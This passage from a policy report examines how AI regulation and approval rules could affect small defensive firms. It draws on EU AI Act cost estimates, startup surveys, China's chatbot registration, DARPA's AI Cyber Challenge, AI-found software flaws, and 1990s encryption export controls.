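Before the correction, Mueller had said that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems the law would treat as high-risk, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That point is fair, since the 10% was also an assumption, but it doesn't justify a calculation that used 100%. The year after the correction, a World Economic Forum article (2022) still repeated the 17% as an overhead on all AI spending.

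### €400,000 for a small company

The other famous number, €400,000, has a better basis. The Center for Data Innovation's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gave it as the maximum cost for a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system. Laurer and colleagues think Mueller added two of their figures, €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A quality management system is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Their estimate for setting one up started at €193,000, so €400,000 is the top of the range.

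It describes a company that makes its first high-risk product and has no quality system. A second product could share most of the cost. The press release also refers to firms that "deploy" a high-risk system, but the duty to have a quality system falls on the supplier.

Commission staff said they left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had a quality system, so including it would be misleading. This reasoning is more convincing for a medical device manufacturer than for a software startup. The Commission's own supporting study said small firms were less likely to have a quality system, and that the initial cost might deter newcomers from developing high-risk AI. One expert it cited estimated the cost at €80,000 to €160,000 for an organisation with 100 employees. For the 12-person security company in the earlier example, €400,000 would be a little over a month's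 spending.

The study also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which small firms are more likely to need. Even the Commission's low estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 is about a tenth of the value added in a year by the average European business with fewer than ten employees (€69,000). For the average large company (€71.6 million), it is about 0.01%. The Commission replied that most of the cost recurs with every new AI product, so a large company with many products wouldn't save as much as it might seem. But a large company can usually spread the cost of each product over more customers.

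Industry groups now quote higher figures. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* says a company with 50 workers could pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, attributes the €320,000 figure to the Commission's original assessment and the €600,000 figure to a 2025 report from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The €320,000 figure falls within the old range for a quality system. All of these figures are forecasts, because the duties they cover haven't taken effect.

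Few defensive tools would face the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Those rules cover safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from that category. The Commission's first draft listed deepfake detectors used by the police as high-risk, but the final law dropped them.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start, the EU postponed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Systems built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Other dates did not change, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties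 for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

Small and medium-sized firms get simpler technical documentation, a quality system in proportion to their size, and lower penalties. The Omnibus extends this relief to "small mid-caps", which the Council of the EU describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A growing company therefore keeps its relief longer, which should weaken the incentive to stay small that economists found among French firms with just under 50 employees. The law firm White & Case cautions in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the simpler route leaves many substantive requirements in place. The App Association said in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus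 Enters* (2026) that the changes addressed several of its members' concerns.

The EU's explanation for the delay is more useful for judging approval rules than any of the cost estimates. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the burden was "heavier than expected" because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The EU could move the deadline while companies kept selling their products. If an approval rule had already been in force, the same problems would have stopped companies from launching new products.

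Part of the AI Act resembles approval. Most suppliers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance, but an outside body must assess some products, including certain systems that identify people by their faces. The Commission expected the review of a product's documents to take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. But according to the supporting study, qualified bodies were "in extremely short supply" and rarely tested products containing software, partly because they feared legal trouble over missed defects. If there are too few reviewers, a startup could wait months for a two-day review. The estimates leave out the cost of this wait, which is likely to exceed the fee and could be the largest cost of the assessment.

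### Did Europeans start fewer AI companies?

The most direct statistical test is a student thesis completed in Milan in December 2025. It uses data on more than 55,000 AI startups from 2005 to 2023 from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies. Using a difference-in-differences method, it compares the EU with the United States before and after April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The number of new AI startups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after the proposal. The result held in several checks, including a comparison with the rest of the world.

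The first duties under the Act didn't apply until February 2025, more than a year after the data end. If the Act caused the fall, it did so because founders and investors expected it to be expensive. That is plausible, since someone planning a hiring-software company in 2021 would have cared about rules due a few years later. Burges Salmon's *EU AI Act how will startups be impacted* describes an early survey of 15 venture investors, in which nine said they would focus on low-risk AI and two on high-risk AI. That sample is too small to show how the whole market reacted. But if founders respond to expectations, an approval rule could deter some of them years before it takes effect, and inflated cost estimates could deter more.

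The fall could also have little to do with the law. If Americans began starting AI companies much faster, the comparison with the United States would show a European loss even if Europeans were also starting more than before. An American boom is a serious possibility because OpenAI released ChatGPT in San Francisco in November 2022, near the end of the period. The comparison with the rest of the world helps with this problem, but it can't separate the law's effect from a slump specific to Europe, which had a war and an energy crisis in 2022.

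The database could also show a decline that didn't happen. Crunchbase often adds a company only when it raises money, so it undercounts startups in the most recent years. If European startups take longer to raise money or attract press coverage, the undercount would be larger for Europe. When European founders register their companies in the United States to please American investors, the data could also show this as a loss for Europe.

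Hiring data suggest that the timing may reflect a wider cycle. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports an AI hiring index whose median across 27 countries was positive from 2018 to 2020, negative from 2021 to 2023, and higher than before in 2024 and 2025. Hiring recovered as the AI Act became law and its first duties began. Expectations of the Act could have frightened people more than the final text did, but a general technology slump that ended in 2024 would produce the same pattern. The paper's employment figures are shares, so they show workers moving between fields, not growth in the total. Investment totals are also a poor guide to small firms, because very large deals made up about 73% of global AI investment by value.

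A stronger study would compare startups within Europe. If the AI Act is responsible, companies making hiring or credit software should have suffered more than companies making translation tools, which face few duties. Jin, Leccese and colleagues improved the evidence on the GDPR with this kind of comparison. Until someone does the same for the AI Act, the thesis gives us reason to take the worry seriously but doesn't reliably measure the damage.

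The wider academic literature is large but adds limited evidence. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026) reviews 45 articles and names the burden on smaller firms as one of three main problems. But the articles it categorises are mostly case studies, engineering evaluations and policy analyses. They explain how compliance could hurt small firms, but few measure how often it does.

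### What founders say

*Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025), published by Semafor in October, reported that regulation had delayed product development at 58% of small European technology companies that develop AI products and at 44% of small American technology companies. The figures come from a survey commissioned by the App Association, for which the polling firm TechnoMetrica questioned more than 1,000 small technology companies in the EU, Britain and the United States.

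The United States had no broad federal AI law, yet 44% of its developers reported delays. The difference of 14 percentage points is therefore a better guide to what European rules might add than the 58% in Europe. If each group had 250 developers, the margin of error on that difference would be about nine points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

However, the survey doesn't establish that the AI Act caused the difference. The App Association combined the EU with Britain, which has no equivalent law, and the Act's high-risk duties hadn't started when the companies answered. The association also blames the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. One member it quotes complains that Apple Intelligence and other features reach Europe late, and Apple has blamed the Digital Markets Act for those delays. Apple has been a major funder of the association.

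The answers about access to AI tools are closer to what API customers would experience under an approval rule. The association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports that 46% of companies had minor delays compared with other regions and 14% had significant ones. The headline that six in ten face delays combines the two groups. Half said delays had slowed innovation or product development, and 29% said they had lost clients or revenue opportunities. About a third of developers had removed or weakened a feature to comply with rules, and 60% had not.

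The association's estimate of the cost is much too high. It says that European and British companies lose an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year. Most of this is money that AI would have saved them if they had got the latest models sooner, which the association calculates as:

operating costs × length of delay × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70

Operating costs are $1.75 million a year. The four numbers are the share of companies that save money with AI, the share that face delays, the share of savings assumed to depend on the delayed models, and an allowance for workarounds. For a one-year delay, the formula gives a loss of about $312,000.

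But the formula treats a company that saves money with AI as if it saved all its operating costs, when the median saving in the same survey was 8.9%. Multiplying by 0.089 reduces the lost savings to about $28,000 for a year's delay and $7,000 for three months. The rest of the estimate is $31,000 to $62,000 in lost revenue, which assumes that a company that loses clients loses 5% to 10% of its sales. The corrected total is $38,000 to $90,000. That is about a quarter to a third of the published figure, but it would still matter to a small company.

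A later survey has a similar problem with its sponsors. It was produced by DutchBasecamp, which helps startups expand abroad, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include several of the largest technology companies. According to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, 79% of founders had faced regulatory friction in the past year, 45% had paused or cancelled features, and 58% had delayed entering another EU country. Nearly a quarter said they spent more than 30% of their budget on compliance. Trebbi and colleagues found that American firms spent between 1% and 4% of their wage bill on compliance, so the founders reporting such high spending are either unusual or counting much more than staff time.

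The founders' answers covered European and national regulation in general. Many of their complaints were about uncertainty, including uncertainty about AI Act duties that didn't yet apply to them. This is consistent with unclear rules causing some of the harm, though founders who are struggling with regulation may be more likely to answer such a survey.

### Who actually leaves?

In the DutchBasecamp survey, 24% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters because of regulation or had already done so. The Commission's Joint Research Centre puts the actual relocation rate at 3.3% to 4.3% for startups with venture capital, and at about a tenth of that for similar companies without it. ITPro cites a finding by the European Investment Bank and the Commission that roughly one in ten European scale-ups (startups that have already grown quickly) has moved abroad.

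These numbers are consistent because considering a move is much easier than making one. If the surveyed founders moved at the rate the research centre found, about one in six of the 24% group would have left. The measured rate includes companies that moved for any reason. About 85% of the scale-ups that left went to the United States, where they could find larger investors and more customers as well as different rules. The higher rate among venture-backed startups suggests that investors strongly influence decisions to move.

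Relocation is also an incomplete measure of the harm, because it leaves out founders who start a company in Boston instead of Berlin and those who give up. The 24% is a poor forecast of how many companies a rule would drive out, but the 4% doesn't include everything Europe might lose.

### The Colorado forecast

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Opponents of AI regulation often quote a forecast by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The institute published the forecast before any of the law's duties applied, and the law has nothing to do with approving frontier models.

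Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, applied the institute's method to the whole country. Their estimate of job losses depends heavily on one assumption. They estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs if such a law slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%, and as many as 713,000 if it reduced productivity by 1%, as the institute projected. The model estimates how many jobs would be lost if productivity fell by 1%, but it can't show that the law would cause that fall.

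A 1% fall is large for a law that covers a limited set of decisions. The law also exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, according to S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025). The state and national forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Colorado has about one in fifty American jobs, so a loss on the same scale everywhere would be about two million jobs, not 713,000. One possible reason is that companies can avoid a state law by moving to another state, which would make Colorado's loss a poor guide to the effect of a national rule.

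The Chamber also reports that a third of small businesses would use less AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. The App Association (2026) repeated those figures in a July letter. These figures describe what owners expect to do under rules most have never had to follow, so they have the same weakness as the relocation survey.

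### Registration in China

China's system is much closer to an approval requirement than anything in Europe or Colorado. Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the services could influence public opinion, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. The process is legally a filing, but companies are expected to complete it before launching, and officials can ask for changes first.

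The company first tests its own model. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The company then applies to its provincial office, which reviews the material and may test the model before passing the application to the national regulator. Much of the work concerns political content, so an approval rule limited to cyberattacks and bioweapons would require different, and possibly fewer, tests.

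Companies usually have to allow several months to register a generative AI service in China. The first group of services opened to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect, but their providers had been dealing with officials beforehand. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, their providers and their provinces. It doesn't publish application dates or rejections, so outsiders can't calculate an average wait or a failure rate.

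By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered, 238 of them that year. The total passed 600 in the autumn of 2025. The regulator therefore cleared about 20 services a month in 2024 and about 30 a month in 2025. This suggests that an approval system can speed up as officials and companies gain experience, but more companies may have been applying and waiting just as long.

Small companies can pass registration. The first group to do so included the startups Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax alongside Baidu and ByteDance, and Baichuan was less than five months old. But these startups had far more money than the 12-person security company, and the register doesn't include companies that gave up or never applied. China's developers have produced the world's strongest open-weight models under this system, so registration hasn't prevented a competitive AI industry. We can't tell whether China would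 have had more startups without registration, because there is no similar country without it to compare China with.

The most useful part of China's rules for other governments is the treatment of API customers. A company that builds an app on an already registered model can use a simpler procedure at the regulator's local office, and companies did this for 105 apps and features in 2024. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese startup that sells banks a tool for finding software flaws would probably not have to register it.

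## Which small firms build defensive tools, and what do they need?

Startups make a significant share of the defensive tools in cybersecurity, so an approval rule that is hard on them could also harm public safety. They have found many of the recent flaws in widely used open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and their tools usually get better when a new AI model comes out. Deepfake detectors and vaccines depend much less on the newest frontier models.

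### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered. In March 2024, DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each to take part (DARPA, 2024). Four of them were among the seven finalists announced that August (DARPA, 2024): Trail of Bits, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse.

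For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. In about six days, the finalists' systems found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25.

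Team Atlanta, a group from Samsung and three universities, won the final with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a small security company in New York, came second with 219.4. The four teams that DARPA had funded as small businesses earned 38% of all the points. Zhang and colleagues class two of those four as academic teams, but the three finalists they class as industry teams (Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse) earned 36%.

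The contest points are a poor estimate of small firms' share of real defensive work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied models instead of competing, and the big security vendors weren't in the final. The ranking also depended heavily on which systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring about halfway through, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. The contest is good evidence that a small company can build a competitive flaw finder, but it doesn't measure how many flaws such companies find in their everyday work.

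### Flaws in software that people use

The best counts come from the open-source projects OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and curl, which transfers data on billions of devices. Both publish security flaws with CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue, and credit whoever found them.

The security startup AISLE found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, according to a company statement quoted in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. It was credited with five of the seven flaws in OpenSSL's April 2026 release. In a curl release that summer, it was credited with six of the 18 flaws, and the next-highest AI-powered organisation with three.

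Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Perhaps a dozen or more of the bugs were confirmed security flaws. AISLE and ZeroPath are startups, but Stenberg doesn't say how many of the fixes came from each company's tools.

A company advertises the projects where it did well, so these shares are probably higher than its share elsewhere. The security firm VulnCheck has counted 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). In Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE's founder claims more than 200 CVEs for the company. If VulnCheck counted all of them, one startup found about a fifth of the total. Anthropic's public list had led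 to 126 CVEs, or about 12%. The estimate of a fifth is rough, because the counts may cover different periods and VulnCheck's reported figures aren't broken down by the size of the finder. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* lists eight active AI programmes for finding flaws, five of which belong to startups.

Large companies do much more of the work on their own products. Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 flaws, and the company credited AI for the surge. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a big security vendor, found 75 bugs with the newest models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. A startup usually can't inspect Microsoft's private code unless Microsoft hires it. Small firms therefore probably matter most in open-source projects, many of which have only a few volunteer maintainers.

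Counting flaws also overstates how much harm the finders prevent. Attackers are known to have exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws in VulnCheck's count. Someone also has to write a fix and get the project to accept it. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs it reported in 70 open-source codebases, and the projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23%. Forrester's *Project Glasswing* predicts that security companies will earn less from finding flaws and more from repairing them.

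### How much does a flaw finder need the newest model?

XBOW, a startup that attacks its customers' systems with their permission to find weak points, tests each new model on flaws that others have already found. Ziegler (2026) reports in *GPT-5.5* that OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of these flaws, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 10%. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) report in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that XBOW's success rate on an earlier test rose from 55% to 79% when it replaced a mixture of older models with GPT-5.

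GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If performance had improved steadily between the two releases, a 90-day delay would have caused testers to miss about ten more flaws in every hundred until the new model arrived. That would be a serious but temporary loss for a company that tests hospitals or banks.

The true loss could be smaller. XBOW sells the product it was testing, and the flaws were already public, so a newer model's training data might have included descriptions of some of them. Models also improve in jumps, so the loss from a delay depends on which model is delayed.

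The software around the model, often called a harness, matters about as much as the model. It selects the files the model reads, checks its answers and lets it run tests. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gave AI agents 615 tasks, with at most $10 and 90 minutes for each. In the harder version, the agent had to find a flaw and repair it while keeping the program working. In the easier version, it received an input that crashed the program and only had to write the repair.

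| Model and harness | Found and repaired a flaw | Repaired a flaw it had been given |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 19.2% | 82.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 10.6% | 77.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands | 5.4% | 68.9% |

With the same model, the better harness roughly doubled the success rate on the harder tasks. Moving to the stronger model raised it by a further 80%. On the easier tasks, the stronger model made little difference. A startup that mainly repairs known flaws could therefore wait for a new model more comfortably than one that looks for unknown flaws. (Automatic tests can miss bad repairs, though. When Zhang and colleagues had experts check patches from two simple AI agents, between 38% and 46% of those that had passed every automatic test were still wrong.)

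AISLE makes the strongest case that a small firm can manage without the newest model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Claude Mythos Preview. All eight models spotted a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. But Fort had already picked out the faulty function, and finding it is a large part of the job in a program with millions of lines. Fort's team also gave six of the models the repaired version three times each, and the models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 attempts. A tool that raised that many false alarms would waste more of a volunteer's time than it saved, unless the harness filtered them out.

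A later comparison on curl avoids some of these problems. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in the program. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then sent in 29 reports, and that within days curl's maintainers had accepted six as security flaws, all of low severity. The maintainers judged the results, and nobody could have found the answers in training data. But ZeroPath, another startup, had also found nothing, so this is evidence only for AISLE's system, not for startups in general. Elsewhere, Fort describes AISLE's models as "widely available or open-source-derived". The widely available ones could include public frontier models, which an approval rule would delay.

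The finalists in DARPA's contest relied heavily on two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, which received about 94% of their spending on models. But teams that spent more didn't always get better results. The 42-b3yond-6ug team relied mainly on fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it crash. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the team spent only $1,100 on models, compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400. It still earned the second-highest score for finding flaws, 70.1 points to Team Atlanta's 79.6. It did much worse on repairs, largely because of a bug in the way it submitted them. Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing alone could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Six of the finalists each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone couldn't, mostly with help from language models.

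The newest model is valuable for finding flaws, but a company can do useful work without it. The newest models may have their clearest advantage in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure how well a model can do this. Defenders sometimes need that ability too, because they can use a working attack to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first.

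A small firm is safer if it can switch suppliers. Five of DARPA's seven finalists used software that could send requests to several companies' models, and both XBOW and AISLE say they use more than one. Having alternatives protects these firms if the government holds back one developer's model, but would help less under a rule that delayed every new frontier model.

A startup can also train its own model. Corma raised $60 million for AI that defends against cyberattacks, and had deployed its first model six weeks before announcing the funding (Forlini, 2026, *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures for AI trained to defend*). The $60 million would cover the roughly $14 million of computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If a defensive startup with that much funding trained a general model from scratch, it could therefore fall under a rule that has a compute threshold but no revenue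 or spending test.

### Detectors, vaccines and model testers

A deepfake detector can run on a small, specialised model. Suppose a startup trains one with 300 million parameters on ten billion short pieces of sound and video. If training takes six operations per parameter for each piece, the total is about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than 1/500,000 of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

A startup that builds deepfake detectors most needs a supply of recent forgeries. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. A frontier language model wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because the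 detector has to learn what the latest generators produce.

An approval rule could even help detector companies. If a new voice generator had to wait 90 days for approval, the companies could use that time to prepare, provided the developer or the regulator gave them samples. They would gain nothing if forgers used an open-weight generator that the rule didn't cover.

Small companies are also important in medicine. Three of the six Covid-19 vaccines that the US government backed in 2020 came from companies that had no approved medicine at the time: Moderna, Novavax and BioNTech, which designed the vaccine it developed with Pfizer. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that 90% of the companies working on antibiotics at the preclinical stage, before human trials, had fewer than 50 employees. Large companies become more important later, in paying for big trials and making millions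 of doses.

The newest AI model would rarely determine how soon a vaccine or drug is ready. Moderna and its government partners settled on the design of their vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials, manufacturing and review took another 11 months. A perfect design tool would have saved two days at most, unless it had produced a vaccine that needed less testing. Better models could save much more time when nobody knows what to target, as with a new kind of antibiotic, but the company would still have to test the drug in people.

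Some biology startups train fairly large models. EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 FLOP in 2024 to train one that designs proteins. That is a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's framework, but a rule specific to biology could be much stricter. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A regulator worried about bioweapons might well choose a similar figure for approval, so a vaccine startup could need permission for its own model even if it never used a frontier one.

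Firms that test AI models for dangerous abilities depend on the newest models more than any other defensive firm, because those are the models they examine. The small organisations METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio were among the outside testers of GPT-5 in 2025. They normally need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. An approval rule that required independent testing would make developers give some outside tester that access and pay for the work. Other startups test the AI systems that ordinary businesses have already installed. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) includes companies that attack a customer's AI to find its weaknesses. These companies can usually start once the customer has the model.

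### When rules create customers

A rule that makes companies protect people can bring business to the firms that sell protection. In a 1995 paper that Abiri cites, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules also push the regulated companies themselves to find better methods, and that the savings can cover part of the cost of complying or even exceed it. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. Porter and van der Linde considered a rule well designed if it set a demanding goal and let companies decide how to reach it.

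Studies support the claim about innovation better than the claim about profit. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer (1997) found that American industries spent more on research after their pollution-control costs rose, but found little evidence that patents increased. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared companies in the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it, and estimated that the market increased the regulated companies' low-carbon patents by up to 10% without reducing their other patents. In a 2017 review, which Abiri also cites, Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can prompt innovation in cleaner technology.

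The lesson for AI depends on what a rule requires. A one-week deadline for repairing serious flaws rewards anyone who invents a faster way to repair them, while a fixed list of pre-launch tests rewards companies for passing, which may or may not make the product safer. None of these studies examined a rule that stops a company from selling anything while it waits for approval.

The GDPR created a privacy technology industry. The International Association of Privacy Professionals listed 44 vendors in 2017 and more than 300 in 2020. One of them, OneTrust, began in 2016 and was worth about $5 billion by the end of 2020. Part of the list's growth probably came from California's privacy law and from more vendors hearing about the list.

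Many of these vendors sold products for showing compliance with privacy law. Websites bought ready-made pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking. In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined British websites that used the five most popular kinds and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they drew from European law. Most of the websites had therefore paid for a compliance product without properly giving visitors the choice the law was meant to protect. Other privacy products, such as software that finds and deletes old customer records, can reduce the damage from a data breach even if no regulator ever asks about it.

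A legal duty can also bring auditing startups fewer customers than they expect. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking it.

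The market for testing frontier models could also be small because a rule might cover few developers. If ten developers each paid $250,000 to test each of four models a year, they would spend $10 million in total, a sixth of what Corma raised from investors. The tests could still be very valuable to the public, but they wouldn't support many startups or replace much business lost elsewhere. Forrester expects a broader market for records showing that a person reviewed an AI security tool's findings before anyone acted on them. Such records might prevent some mistakes, but a company could fill them in without reading the findings.

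Fear of attack creates demand for security tools without any new rule. Holmes, in *'Nobody's Ready'*, describes a corporate spending spree on security after AI began finding many bugs. At the software startup Atomicwork, the chief executive told about 30 engineers to drop everything else and work on security. A company that fears an attack will suffer if its security product fails, so it has more reason to check that the product works than a company that buys one only to satisfy an inspector.

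The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to paying for real repairs. It covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must deal with security flaws for a support period of normally at least five years. They must also check the open-source components they use and tell the maintainers about flaws they find. This could bring paying customers to firms like AISLE and Trail of Bits, whose services the volunteers who maintain open-source software can rarely afford. Manufacturers must report exploited flaws from September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027, so it is too early to measure the effect.

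The same law will also cost some defensive startups money. Its list of important products includes firewalls and intrusion detection systems, whose makers will generally need an outside assessment before selling them in Europe. A startup that makes an intrusion detector could gain customers because of the Act but have to wait for approval before selling to them.

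## Did earlier controls on dangerous tools slow defenders?

American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s weakened products that ordinary people relied on, and American rules on dangerous pathogens after 2001 probably made research on vaccines and treatments slower and more expensive. A 2013 international control on hacking software threatened the people who report and repair software flaws, but governments changed it before most of the predicted harm could happen. The corrections took between four and ten years. Most of the evidence is testimony. The one before-and-after study, on pathogens, is hard to interpret because funding was rising so fast during the period it covers.

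### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects a hospital's records from thieves, but it also hides the messages of criminals and foreign governments from intelligence agencies. In the 1990s, American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but they generally needed a State Department licence to export a product that kept messages secret, as they would for a weapon.

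*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 report by an expert committee of the National Research Council, found that the government used the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption and to learn what companies were building. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to eavesdrop, so they valued delay in itself.

Mass-market software could be exempt from the State Department's licence if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with an $83,000 computer that would have needed 15 days to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit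 and thought it was probably a political compromise.

Americans ended up with weak encryption too. About half of American technology companies' sales were abroad, and one version of a product is cheaper to sell and support than two. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption worldwide. Netscape sold a stronger version of its browser in shops, but far more Americans used the weaker one that anyone could download. The rules exempted software that only checks a user's identity, yet most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for secure logins, removed its encryption code to avoid any risk of breaking them.

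The committee also heard about a break-in at a multinational company's support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made that difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

Officials said they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies replied that this left out the time they spent beforehand negotiating changes to their products, and that companies expecting a refusal never applied. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, though its government contacts had described the approval as a rubber stamp. Some companies complained only in confidence because they feared hurting their next application. An AI regulator's approval rate and average review time could mislead in the same way. A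 fair measure would count the time from a developer's first contact with the regulator and include developers that give up.

The committee thought the rules hurt smaller companies more, because those companies had no legal staff to deal with them and were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products altogether. The committee gave no figures for this, and it couldn't estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. One trade group cited known losses of $160 million in 1993, while another estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk.

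The export controls achieved some of the delay the government wanted. The National Research Council accepted that they had slowed the spread of encryption abroad, because American companies dominated the world market and foreign ones rarely built encryption into general-purpose products. But major powers made their own, which the rules couldn't prevent. It was also unclear how much of the delay came from the rules, since few Americans used encryption either, even though they were free to.

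The committee recommended relaxing the controls but not abolishing them. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a single technical review. This came eight years after the 40-bit arrangement of 1992, which had itself relaxed stricter rules.

Weak encryption outlasted the rules because many websites never switched it off. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on an encryption method. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) showed that an attacker between them could alter the browser's request so that the site used an export-strength key, then break the key and read the traffic. After a week of preparatory computing, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. The method worked on 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular. In 2016, Nimrod Aviram and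 colleagues described another attack that exploited export-strength encryption and threatened a third of all secure web servers. These demonstrations don't show how often real attackers used the weakness. Website operators share the blame because they had 15 years to turn the old settings off.

### Hacking software

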